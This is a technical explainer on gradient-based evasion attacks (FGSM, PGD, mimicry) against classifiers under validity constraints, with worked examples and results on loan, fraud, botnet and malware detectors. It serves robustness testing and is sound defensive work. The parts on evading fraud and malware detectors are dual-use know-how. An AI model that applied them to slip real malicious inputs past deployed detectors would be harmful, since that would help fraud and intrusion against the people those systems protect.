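# Gradient-based evasion attacks under validity constraints: step size, displacement budget and the trade-off between success and validity

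## Background: evasion attacks and valid inputs

An evasion attack changes an input at prediction time so that a trained classifier gives it the wrong label. Researchers showed in 2004 that spam filters were vulnerable to such attacks, and in 2013 that image classifiers were too, according to NIST (2025), the US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The best-known attacks since then use gradients. The attacker calculates which small changes move the classifier's output fastest towards the wrong label, makes them, and repeats.

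An attacker altering a photograph has little to worry about beyond flipping the model's decision. Most small changes to a loan application, a network flow record or a sentence produce something that could not exist, so the attacker must flip the decision while keeping the input valid. These goals often conflict, and how strongly they conflict depends partly on the step size, the number of steps and the total distance allowed from the original, all of which the attacker chooses.

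### Scores, boundaries and gradients

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, for example a loan application to "repaid" or "defaulted". It reads the application as a feature vector x, a list of numbers with one entry per feature (income, loan amount and so on). In many classifiers, a function g turns this vector into a single number, the decision score, and a threshold turns the score into a label. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) uses a threshold of zero, labelling scores below it "legitimate" and all other scores "malicious". The decision boundary is the set of vectors whose score is exactly at the threshold, and an evasion attack moves a malicious sample across this boundary.

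The gradient of the score with respect to the input is a list with one number per feature. Each number gives the rate at which the score changes when that feature rises a little and the others stay put. (Training uses a gradient too, but with respect to the model's weights. Here the weights stay as they are and the input moves.)

A toy classifier with three features has the score g(x) = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃. The score is linear, so its gradient equals its weights, (2, −3, 1), at every point. The input x = (0.9, 0.3, 0.5) scores 1.4 and counts as malicious. To lower the score, the attacker should decrease the first feature and increase the second. Subtracting 0.4 from the first and adding 0.3 to the second lowers the score by 1.7 to −0.3, which flips the label to legitimate. In a neural network the gradient differs from point to point, so the attacker has to recompute it as the input changes. A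 decision-tree model has no useful gradient, since its score stays flat and then jumps.

An attacker needs the model's internals to compute the exact gradient, and the white-box assumption is that the attacker knows the model. NIST defines this broadly as full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and concedes that it is a very strong assumption. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test a system against the worst adversary it could face. In a black-box attack, the attacker can do little more than submit inputs and read the outputs.

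### Why an altered image is still an image

A digital image is a grid of pixel values, usually whole numbers from 0 to 255. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, give that range as their example of a constraint on image attacks. No constraint links one pixel's value to another's, so any grid of values within the range is a valid image, even if it shows only noise. If an attacker pushes a pixel to 260, clipping it to 255 makes it valid again. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026), clipping is enough for images, but tables mix continuous, integer and categorical features, each with its own range.

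Now take a loan. In records from the American lending platform Lending Club, the monthly instalment I follows from the loan amount L, the monthly interest rate R and the term in months T. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, write the rule as

I = L · R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1).

A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of 332.14. Suppose the gradient points towards a slightly lower instalment and the attacker sets it to 325. The change is about 2%, and 325 is an ordinary instalment, but it is inconsistent with the loan's other terms. A simple check in the lender's software could reject the record before the classifier scored it. A small step can also turn a sentence into an invalid input, because there is no word halfway between two words.

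### Four kinds of constraint

A validity constraint is a rule that every real input of the domain obeys. For tabular data (data in rows and columns, like the loan records), *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) distinguishes four kinds, which together cover every rule in the four datasets it uses.

| Kind | Example of the rule | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
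| Immutability | A borrower cannot edit a credit bureau's file | Deleting a past default from the file |
| Range | Age lies between 0 and 120 | Age 130 |
| Type | A payment card has exactly one brand | Half Visa, half Mastercard |
| Relation between features | Total debt = mortgage debt + card debt | Lowering total debt alone |

Since a classifier accepts only numbers, developers usually use one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column and puts a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. Visa might be (1, 0, 0) and Mastercard (0, 1, 0). A gradient step treats these columns as ordinary quantities and can produce (0.5, 0.5, 0), a card that is half Visa and half Mastercard. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for fraud and credit-risk models, uses this mixture as its illustration. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva,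 Maia and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways a one-hot block can fail: an entry other than 0 or 1, more than one 1, or no 1 at all.

Immutability differs from the other constraints because it concerns what the attacker can change. A record with a different date of birth is possible, but this applicant cannot produce it, even dishonestly. The valid set (all feature vectors that satisfy every constraint) therefore differs from one original input to the next. Zeng and colleagues treat whether a record is possible separately from whether the attacker can produce it, and their results support doing so. On a dataset of online card payments, an attack that kept the card categories intact achieved 93.7 valid flips on average over three runs. When they also froze the fields that a fraudster cannot change, the average fell to 4.3.

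Real datasets have many rules. Simonetto and colleagues (2021) counted 94 range conditions, 19 immutable features and 10 relations in the Lending Club data, and 324 immutable features and 360 relations in CTU-13, a collection of traffic from ordinary computers and botnets (networks of hijacked machines). Researchers do not always enforce all of these rules. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, reviewed 53 papers and found that 38 enforced ranges and types, 33 enforced immutability, 28 enforced relations between features, and only 13 enforced all of these.

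### Measuring the size of a change

The change in the toy example was δ = (−0.4, 0.3, 0). Attack papers measure such a vector with one of four distances, or norms:

- ℓ0 counts the entries that differ from zero: 2.
- ℓ1 adds up the absolute values: 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7.
- ℓ2 is the straight-line distance: √(0.16 + 0.09) = 0.5.
- ℓ∞ is the largest single entry, ignoring its sign: 0.4.

The displacement budget, ε, is the largest distance allowed between the altered input and the original, measured in a specified norm. With ε = 0.5, the change above just fits the budget in ℓ2 but exceeds it in ℓ1.

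The choice of norm also affects which changes an attack can make. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) points out that an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ limit restricts the size of the changes but may let the attacker alter many features, whereas an ℓ0 limit restricts the number of features altered but not how much each one changes. According to Simonetto and colleagues, ℓ∞ is conventionally considered suitable for continuous features, ℓ1 for binary features, and ℓ2 for a mixture.

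A change of 1 is trivial for an amount in euros but large for a loan term in years, so testers rescale the features first. Ben-Tov and colleagues divide each change by the range of its feature. Rescaling does not solve the problem for categorical features. If each category has its own 0-or-1 column, swapping Visa for Mastercard changes two columns by 1 each, an ℓ2 distance of about 1.41, so a budget of 0.5 forbids every change of category. Ben-Tov and colleagues avoid this by applying their ℓ∞ limit only to features with a natural order and controlling the number of altered features separately.

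For images, a small distance is taken to mean that a person would still see the same picture. This assumption does not hold for tabular data. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant whose employment status changes from "employed" to "unemployed". Only one feature has changed, so the ℓ0 distance is 1, but the lender may now have good reason to refuse the loan.

### The full problem

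An attack on structured data has to meet three conditions together. Given a classifier f, an input x with correct label y, a budget ε and the valid set V, find a change δ such that

- f(x + δ) ≠ y (the label flips),
- ‖δ‖ ≤ ε (the change stays within the budget),
- x + δ ∈ V (the altered input is valid).

Simonetto and colleagues (2024) state the problem this way, and Ben-Tov and colleagues do the same but replace the norm with a more general cost function. When there are more than two classes, the attacker can accept any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or require a particular one (a targeted attack). With two classes there is only one wrong label, so the two kinds of attack are the same.

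Image attacks also try to change the model's prediction within a displacement budget, but their only validity requirement is that pixel values stay in range, which clipping enforces. This leaves a simple ball or box around the original input x to search. Further validity constraints exclude parts of that region. An equality constraint, such as the instalment formula, leaves only a curved surface within it.

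### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs whose label flips, whether or not they remain valid. The valid success rate is the share that flip the label, satisfy the constraints and stay within the budget. Robust accuracy is the classifier's accuracy under attack, and in constrained tests an invalid altered input counts as a failed attack.

Suppose a tester attacks 100 inputs, all of which the classifier labelled correctly beforehand, and gets these (invented) results:

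| Outcome | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Label flips; input valid and within budget | 12 |
| Label flips; input breaks a constraint | 68 |
| Label does not flip | 20 |

The attack success rate is 80% and the valid success rate is 12%. Robust accuracy is 88% because the 68 impossible inputs that evaded the classifier count as failed attacks. A tester who didn't check validity would have reported a robust accuracy of 20% and concluded that the classifier was fragile.

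Valid success rate and robust accuracy add up to 100% here only because the classifier made no mistakes before the attack. Papers differ in how they treat inputs that were already misclassified, which makes their percentages hard to compare. Ben-Tov and colleagues divide by the whole test set, so such an input can count as a success. In their 2024 experiments, Simonetto and colleagues attack only correctly classified inputs from the class that matters, for example rejected loans.

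Gaps as wide as the one in the invented example also occur in practice. When Simonetto and colleagues ran projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard multi-step gradient attack, against a neural network on the botnet data, it flipped the label of every record, but none of the altered records was valid. On the Lending Club data, Zeng and colleagues found that an attack without constraints produced an average of 3.7 valid flips, about one in every thousand flips. Against the same classifier and with the same budget, an attack that enforced the instalment formula at every step and altered only fields within a borrower's control produced an average of 2,832.3. A low valid success rate may therefore be due to a poorly designed attack as much as to a robust classifier.

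### Vectors and the objects behind them

The discussion so far concerns feature space, the space of vectors that a classifier takes as input. The real objects, such as web pages, loan applications and network connections, belong to problem space. A feature mapping converts each object to a vector. Pierazzi and colleagues explain that this mapping usually has no inverse, so an attacker who has found a promising vector may be unable to build any object that produces it.

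Ben-Tov and colleagues give an example of an invalid altered vector for a phishing page, a fake site that collects passwords. The vector describes a page on which 100% of the links are empty and 20% lead to other sites, which is impossible. Network records have similar dependencies. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) notes that packet counts constrain the number of bytes per packet. A vector that breaks this relation describes traffic that no real connection could generate.

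Validity constraints are meant to describe which feature vectors correspond to real objects, but an incomplete set will allow some impossible vectors. The alternative is to edit the object itself, which guarantees validity by construction. Simonetto and colleagues observe that this takes more computation and requires someone to specify suitable edits for each domain. For this reason, general-purpose testing tools tend to work in feature space.

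### Who runs these attacks

The people who run evasion attacks are mostly researchers, and developers who want to know how well a model will withstand them. Biggio and colleagues presented their gradient attack as a way for designers to compare and choose between classifiers. Of the 53 papers in the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues, 24 address tabular data in general, 19 cybersecurity, 5 finance and 5 other applications. The 2024 paper by Simonetto and colleagues uses typical datasets, which cover phishing addresses, loan applications, botnet traffic and the survival of intensive-care patients. It is not obvious who would want to attack a survival predictor, so the attack is more useful there for checking how small a change in a patient's measurements can reverse the prognosis.

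Attackers have a clear motive to evade fraud detection. Payment-card fraud cost $33.41 billion worldwide in 2024, according to Zeng and colleagues, and there are too many transactions for people to review by hand. For developers, Silva and colleagues have released AURORA, an open-source tool that attacks a tabular model in several ways and gives implausible results lower scores. They test it on a network-intrusion detector.

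There is little evidence that criminals use gradient methods. NIST describes a study in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. Attackers had made the examples by cropping, masking or blurring images, without optimising anything.

Not all researchers test attacks under validity constraints yet. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a study of intrusion detection, lets the attacker change every retained feature and leaves constraints on immutability, types, ranges and relations between features to future work.

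## Gradient descent within a displacement budget

The first evasion attacks targeted linear classifiers, whose weights show directly which features to change. Non-linear classifiers seemed safer. In 2013, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov attacked their own non-linear detector of malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive strategy worked on only 0.025% of the files. They suspected that the model's non-linear transformation was too hard to invert. Biggio and Roli (2017) disagree in *Wild Patterns*, arguing that the strategy suited linear classifiers and was too simple for this one. An attacker doesn't need to invert the transformation, because the gradient gives the direction in which the classifier's score changes fastest. Biggio and colleagues, including Šrndić and Laskov, published an attack based on this idea, also in 2013.

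### The algorithm line by line

The attacker starts with a malicious sample x⁰ and looks for the vector x that solves

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ ε,

where g is the decision score (below zero means "legitimate") and d is a distance that suits the application. A score just below zero would already flip the label, but the defender could catch such a sample by moving the threshold slightly. For that reason Biggio and colleagues push the score as low as the budget allows. In its basic form, their algorithm runs as follows:

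1. Start at x⁰.
2. Compute the gradient of g at the current point and rescale it to length 1.
3. Move a distance α in the opposite direction.
4. If the new point lies farther than ε from x⁰, project it back onto the edge of the allowed region.
5. Go back to step 2, unless the score has stopped changing. In that case, output the current point.

With an ℓ2 budget, projecting means shortening the total change to length ε without altering its direction.

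The earlier toy classifier g(x) = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ has gradient (2, −3, 1), whose length is √14 ≈ 3.74. If the attack starts at x⁰ = (0.9, 0.3, 0.5) with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and a step size of 0.2, a full step lowers the score by 0.2 × 3.74 ≈ 0.75.

| Iteration | Distance from x⁰ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.6, projected back to 0.5 | −0.47 |
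| 4 | 0.7, projected back to 0.5 | −0.47 |

The label flips at the second iteration. The fourth iteration ends at the same point as the third, so the run stops. The hand-picked change (−0.4, 0.3, 0) also has length 0.5, but it lowers the score only to −0.3.

The published stopping rule contains an error. It ends the run once the new score minus the old one is below a small positive constant. Any step that lowers the score meets this condition, so a literal implementation would stop after the first such step. A follow-up, *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), repeats the error. *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?* (2017) uses the absolute value of the difference, which must be the intended condition. That paper also extends the attack to more than two classes by replacing g with the true class's score minus the highest score of any other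 class.

### A test on PDF files

Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on classifiers that separate malicious from benign PDF files, using 500 files of each kind. Each of the roughly 100 features counts how often a certain keyword occurs in the file. Removing content from a PDF tends to corrupt it, so the attack could only raise counts. They measured displacement by ℓ1 distance, which here equals the number of added keywords, and varied the budget from 0 to 50. They set each classifier's threshold so that 0.5% of benign files were flagged, then measured the share of malicious files that got through.

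A support vector machine (SVM) scores an input by its similarity to selected training samples, the support vectors. In a linear SVM, this score reduces to a weighted sum of the features. Attacks on linear SVMs almost always succeeded with 5 to 10 additions. The gradient of a weighted sum is the same everywhere, so the attack raised one count to its cap of 100, then moved on to the next most useful one. SVMs with an RBF kernel, which measures similarity as exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), were harder to evade. The attack succeeded only slightly less often when Biggio and colleagues computed the gradients on a substitute classifier trained on 100 samples instead of on the target.

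Neural networks seemed much more robust than SVMs. The formula for their gradient shows why. For a network with one hidden layer, whose score g lies between 0 and 1,

∂g/∂xᵢ = g(x)(1 − g(x)) · Σₖ wₖ δₖ(x)(1 − δₖ(x)) vₖᵢ,

where δₖ is the output of hidden neuron k, vₖᵢ is the weight from feature i to that neuron, and wₖ is the weight from the neuron to the output. The factor g(1 − g) is 0.25 when the network is undecided (g = 0.5) but only about 0.001 when it is nearly certain that a file is malicious (g = 0.999). The hidden neurons contribute similar factors. Far from the decision boundary, then, the score is almost flat. Rescaling the gradient to length 1 restores the length of the step, but a step across a plateau barely changes the score, and the stopping rule ends the run. For most malicious files, the search stopped after a few iterations without finding a way through.

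### Imitating legitimate samples

To give the search a slope to follow, Biggio and colleagues add a second term to the objective:

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ exp(−d(x, xᵢ)/h).

The sum runs over n legitimate samples xᵢ. Each contributes nearly 1 if x is close to it and nearly 0 if x is far away, and the bandwidth h sets how quickly the contribution falls with distance. The sum therefore estimates how dense legitimate samples are around x, and minimising F moves the attack towards denser areas. Biggio and colleagues call this the mimicry component.

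The weight λ sets how much resemblance matters relative to a low score, and λ = 0 gives the plain attack. The effect of the new term scales with λ/(nh), which must be at least comparable to the range of g to make a difference. The PDF test used the 50 nearest legitimate files (n = 50), h = 10 and λ = 500, so λ/(nh) was 1.

Mimicry made the attack on linear SVMs less successful. A linear score has the same gradient everywhere, so pulling the attack in another direction means it needs more additions to lower the score by the same amount. Mimicry raised the success rate considerably against an RBF SVM with γ = 1, and even more against neural networks, because the density term can have a nonzero gradient where g is flat. The networks had therefore seemed robust partly because the plain attack failed to find evading vectors that existed within the budget.

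In an experiment on handwritten digits, the attack altered an image of a 3 so that a linear SVM would classify it as a 7. It ran for 500 steps, each changing the total grey level by 10. Without mimicry, the score fell quickly, but the image looked little like a 7. With mimicry (λ = 10), the score fell more slowly, and the image resembled a mixture of the two digits.

Another reason to stay near legitimate samples is that training does not determine the score in regions without data, so an attacker who relies on a substitute classifier cannot be confident that the real one will agree with it there. However, according to the 2014 follow-up, mimicry can make the search miss evading vectors in empty regions, which matters most when the budget is tight. Mimicry also does not guarantee validity, since a loan record can lie very close to real ones and still violate the instalment formula.

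### Sign steps and PGD

The best direction for a step depends on the norm of the budget. For the toy classifier and a budget of 0.5, the changes that lower the score most are:

| Norm | Best change | New score |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | (0, +0.5, 0) | −0.10 |
| ℓ2 | (−0.27, +0.40, −0.13) | −0.47 |
| ℓ∞ | (−0.5, +0.5, −0.5) | −1.60 |

Under an ℓ1 budget, the attacker does best to put the whole displacement into the feature with the largest weight, as the attack on linear SVMs did with its keyword counts. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best move is along the gradient. An ℓ∞ budget limits each feature separately, so the attacker can move all of them by the full ε and needs only the sign of each gradient entry.

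Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned the ℓ∞ case into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x⁰ + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x⁰, y)).

Here L is the loss, which grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct label y. The plus sign is there because the attacker wants the loss to rise. In a linear model with n features and weights of average size m, such a step changes the score by εmn. An image has many pixels, so tiny changes to all of them can add up to a large change in the score.

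For a two-class linear classifier, FGSM finds the change within the box that increases the loss most. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied it to a logistic regression model that distinguishes 3s from 7s, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. For a neural network, FGSM is only an approximation, because it assumes that the gradient is the same across the whole box as at the starting point. Even so, a network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images.

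PGD replaces the single leap with many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y))),

where Π is the projection. An ℓ∞ budget allows a box around x⁰, so projecting means clipping each feature to within ε of its original value. For images, the attack also clips to the range of valid pixel values. The loop is essentially the one that Biggio and colleagues published in 2013, with the loss in place of the score and signs in place of a unit vector. Biggio and Roli list such attacks among the ideas that researchers on deep networks rediscovered independently.

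Mądry and colleagues also start PGD from random points in the box, in case one starting point leads to a poor result. For each of several images, they ran it from 100,000 random starts. The runs ended at points that were far apart but had very similar losses. They therefore conjecture that no attack that uses only gradients will do much better than PGD. Their evidence comes from images, where the box is the whole search region.

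The attack's success also depends on which point it returns. The 2013 algorithm returns the last point it reaches. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found that the PGD implementations in the four most-used Python attack libraries also returned the last point, even when an earlier point had flipped the label and the last one had not. They propose keeping track of the best point so far.

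### Fixed budget or smallest change

All the attacks described so far are fixed-budget attacks: they do as much damage as they can within ε. A minimum-norm attack instead looks for the smallest change that flips the label:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x⁰ + δ) ≠ y.

For the toy classifier, the smallest such change has an ℓ2 length of about 1.4/3.74 ≈ 0.37, just enough to reach the boundary. The fixed-budget attack continues to a length of 0.5.

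A fixed-budget attack gives the success rate at one value of ε, while a minimum-norm attack gives a distance for every input, from which the tester can work out the success rate at any budget. To compare the two families, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, ran fixed-budget attacks at a series of budgets to find the smallest at which each succeeded. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on image classifiers and allowed each attack 2,000 passes through the model per image. For every image, they recorded the smallest successful change that any attack found. An attack's optimality score measures how close it comes to these minimums across all budgets, with 100% for an attack that always matches them.

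On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the best attack of each family scored as follows:

| Norm | Best minimum-norm attack | Best fixed-budget attack |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | PGD-ℓ0, 66.7% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD-ℓ1, 90.9% |
| ℓ2 | DDN, 92.9% | APGD, 92.9% |
| ℓ∞ | PDPGD, 90.8% | APGD-t, 97.6% |

The APGD attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. Neither family is always better, and the one large gap between them is in ℓ0, where the attacker wants to change as few features as possible. The weakest implementation of FGSM scored 62.9% in ℓ∞, which suggests how much a single-step attack can miss. Nearly all the top attacks rescale the gradient, as the 2013 algorithm did, but none of the first-ranked attacks keeps a constant step size.

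Biggio and Roli disagree with Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) about whether testers should use maximum-confidence or minimum-norm attacks, but both groups object to testing at a single budget. Biggio and Roli argue that minimum-norm attacks are good for measuring how sensitive a model is, but that a real attacker has no reason to stop at the boundary. They recommend maximum-confidence attacks at a series of increasing budgets. Scionis, Melis and colleagues, in *Adversarial Frontiers*, prefer minimum-norm attacks because these trace the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε, and the curves of two models can cross. When they varied ε under an ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of their 20 defended models moved by at least five places in the ranking.

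For structured data, going well past the boundary has a practical advantage. If a vector has only just crossed it, rounding a count to a whole number may be enough to push it back.

### When the gradient is flat

Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, studied when plain gradient descent fails. They attacked RBF SVMs and varied γ, which controls how fast similarity fades with distance. An attack counted as successful if it flipped the label within 30 steps. These are the results for turning a handwritten 1 into a 2:

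| γ | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 100% | 90.1% | 68.9% | 36.3% | 1.5% |
| Accuracy without attack | 99.5% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 98.6% |

Against linear SVMs the success rate was always 100%. The collapse at larger γ follows from the kernel. At a squared distance of 20 from a support vector, the similarity exp(−20γ) is 0.37 for γ = 0.05 but only 0.00005 for γ = 0.5. At the larger γ, the score is almost flat across a wide gap between the two classes. A sample can get stuck there, or even drift away from the boundary as it becomes less similar to its original class without becoming more similar to the other.

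Han and Rubinstein present a well-chosen γ as a defence against gradient descent, but their results give reason to doubt that it protects against other attacks. On the ten-digit task with γ = 0.5, plain descent succeeded about 24% of the time. When they followed the gradient of the ratio between the two highest class scores, the success rate rose to 100%, with changes of about the same size. The ratio method does not work with only two classes, so they could not repeat this check on the models in the table.

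Researchers call it gradient masking when a model's gradient does not point usefully towards nearby inputs that would fool it. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) identifies it as one of the most common reasons a defence looks effective and later fails. It can also happen in models with no defence. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020), the gradient of an ordinary image classifier had a size of 2.07 on images where FGSM succeeded and 0.03 where it failed. A black-box attack did better against the same model, so at least some of FGSM's failures were not due to the model's robustness.

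The remedy is often to change what the attack optimises. In the neural network formula above, the factor g(1 − g) comes from the last operation, which squeezes a raw score (a logit) into the range from 0 to 1. An attacker who optimises the logit instead removes that factor, although the hidden neurons can still flatten the slope. The choice of loss may explain why, in AttackBench, one implementation of APGD scored 39.1% in ℓ∞ on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, while another scored 97%. Cinà and colleagues note that the weaker one used the standard cross-entropy loss and the stronger one used a loss built from differences between logits.

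*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists signs that an attack's search has failed: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, or the success rate stays below 100% with an unlimited budget. Pintor and colleagues check for the last sign automatically, reasoning that an unlimited search region contains samples of every class.

Validity constraints make that check less reliable. If an attacker can only raise counts, or cannot change certain fields, there may be no reachable vector with the other label, and even a perfect attack would fail on that input. A success rate below 100% could then come from the constraints or from a flat gradient, and the tester has to examine the loss and gradient on the failed inputs to tell which.

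## What step size, iteration count and budget each control

A tester running PGD chooses the budget ε, the step size α and the number of iterations T. The budget determines which points the attack may return, and the product αT limits which of them it can reach. If αT is too small, the attack never gets near the edge of the allowed region, so the measured success rate reflects a smaller budget than the one the tester reports.

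### The reach rule

Take sign steps under an ℓ∞ budget, with the attack starting at the original input x⁰. In each iteration a feature moves up by α, moves down by α, or stays put if its gradient entry is zero. Clipping then returns it to the interval from xᵢ⁰ − ε to xᵢ⁰ + ε. The original value lies at the centre of that interval, so clipping can only bring the feature closer to it. After T iterations, therefore,

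|xᵢᵀ − xᵢ⁰| ≤ min(ε, αT)

for every feature i. The right-hand side is the attack's reach. The same bound holds for the ℓ2 distance when each step has ℓ2 length α, because T such steps cannot add up to more than αT.

With a step size of α = 0.001 and T = 10 iterations, no feature moves by more than 0.01. Raising the budget from 0.1 to 0.2 therefore doesn't change the points the attack passes through, because no clipping occurs at either budget.

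Few features reach the bound, because the gradient entry would have to keep the same sign at every step. With ten steps of ε/10, a single step in the wrong direction leaves the feature at 0.8ε. With a random start, the distance a feature must travel to reach the bound ranges from near zero to 2ε, depending on where it begins.

The budget also doesn't determine how an attack spreads its changes. Under an ℓ1 budget, for example, it can make a few large changes or many small ones. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, kept the ℓ1 budget fixed and also capped the change to each colour value in an image. On CIFAR-10, a cap of 16/255 lowered one attack's success rate only from 96.0% to 92.7%, although the capped and uncapped attacks altered the images in quite different ways.

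### Steps that land on corners

Steps can also be too large. Each feature's allowed interval is 2ε wide, so if α is at least 2ε, one step from anywhere inside the interval takes the feature to the edge or past it, and clipping brings it back to the edge. Every changeable feature with a non-zero gradient entry therefore ends up exactly ε above or below its original value, however small the entry is. If the attacker can change every feature and no gradient entry is zero, the new point is a corner of the box. The next iteration moves to another corner, or stays at the same one if no gradient sign has changed.

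A step of ε from x⁰ reaches a corner, so the first iteration of PGD from x⁰ with α ≥ ε gives the same point as FGSM.

The table shows how far a single feature is displaced during an example attack with a budget of 0.1. The loss is highest when the feature is 0.065 above its original value.

| α | After 1 step | After 9 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
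| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

The smallest step runs out of iterations before reaching the peak. The step of 0.01 gets to within 0.005 of the peak and stays there. The step of 0.2 alternates between the two edges and happens to be at the worse one after ten iterations.

Corner-hopping does no harm against a linear classifier, because the first step already finds the best point in the box. Many networks are nearly linear across a small enough box, so large steps often do little harm. Where the loss surface curves, they can weaken the attack considerably. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, tests PGD with ten iterations and three step sizes. It measures success as the relative drop in AUROC (how reliably a detector ranks generated images above real ones) on detectors that the attack did not use. At a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031,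 success was 64.8% with α = 0.01, 57.6% with 0.03 and 40.1% with 0.05. Even the smallest step could cross the whole box in ten iterations, so the drop in success came from overly coarse steps. When the budget was twice as large, the step of 0.03 did best, at 78.7%.

### Three sweeps on a malware classifier

Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, varied each of the three settings in turn. Their classifier is a neural network with two hidden layers that takes 2,381 features of a Windows program as input and is more than 95% accurate. They standardised the features, so a budget of 0.1 means a tenth of a standard deviation. The attack starts at x⁰ and takes sign steps towards the label "benign". The success rate is the share of malware samples that the network labels benign after the attack.

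With α = 0.01 and T = 100, the steps could cover a distance of 1.0, far more than any budget in the first sweep. The budget alone set the reach:

| Budget ε | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 3.10% | 3.50% | 5.24% | 22.37% | 72.04% |

Most of the 3.10% is probably malware that the classifier missed even before the attack. The measure includes those samples, and a run with a budget of only 0.0005 also gave 3.10%.

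In the second sweep, Acharya and Zhang kept the budget at 0.01 and the iteration count at 100, and raised the step size from 0.001 to 0.1. Success stayed at about 3.5%. Even the smallest step was enough to cover the full budget, since 100 × 0.001 is ten times as large. The results also support the corner argument, under which all steps of at least 2ε, here 0.02, should take the attack through the same sequence of corners and so give identical results. The success rates for 0.02 and 0.1 are both 3.49%. Acharya and Zhang repeated the sweep with three other objectives, and for each one the success rate is the same at every step size from 0.02 up.

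They conclude that step size has only a secondary effect. A budget of 0.01 is a weak test of that conclusion because almost no attacks succeed at that budget, whatever the other settings. With one of the other objectives and a budget of 0.1, doubling the step size from 0.005 to 0.01 raised the success rate from 50.01% to 52.73%, which is still a small effect compared with the budget's.

The third sweep varied the number of iterations, with a budget of 0.1 and α = 0.005. Ten iterations gave 21.71%, 50 gave 71.76%, and 100 or more gave 72.04%. Acharya and Zhang attribute this to diminishing returns, with more iterations making the search more thorough until it converges. The reach rule is a simpler explanation. Ten steps of 0.005 cover only 0.05, so the first run was in effect an attack with half the stated budget, and its 21.71% is close to the 22.37% for a budget of 0.05. Fifty steps cover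 0.25, enough to reach the whole box, and further iterations added only 0.28 points.

The same comparison is possible for the other three objectives, each of which adds a term that penalizes large differences between the altered and original samples. The KL term compares a sample's original and altered feature vectors after rescaling each to sum to 1, the ℓ2 term is the distance between those vectors, and the MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) term compares the whole batch of altered samples with the original batch.

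| Objective | 10 steps of 0.005, budget 0.1 or 0.2 | 100 steps of 0.01, budget 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 21.71% | 22.37% |
| With KL term | 18.02% | 17.69% |
| With ℓ2 term | 2.84% | 2.85% |
| With MMD term | 19.91% | 17.43% |

For the ℓ2 and MMD rows, the ten-step runs could cover only a quarter of the stated budget of 0.2. The match is loosest for MMD, but even there the ten-step result is far from the 94.91% that the attack achieved when it could use the full budget.

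The ℓ2 penalty held success down to 3.51% at a budget of 0.2, even with enough iterations to reach the edge. A rough calculation shows why. Moving all 2,381 features by 0.2 produces an ℓ2 distance of 0.2 × √2381 ≈ 9.8, which the penalty, with a weight of 1, adds to the objective. The classification loss was about 6.6 in the run with the smallest budget, so even a complete change of verdict would not offset the penalty for moving to a corner. A large budget therefore helps little when the objective keeps the attack near its starting point.

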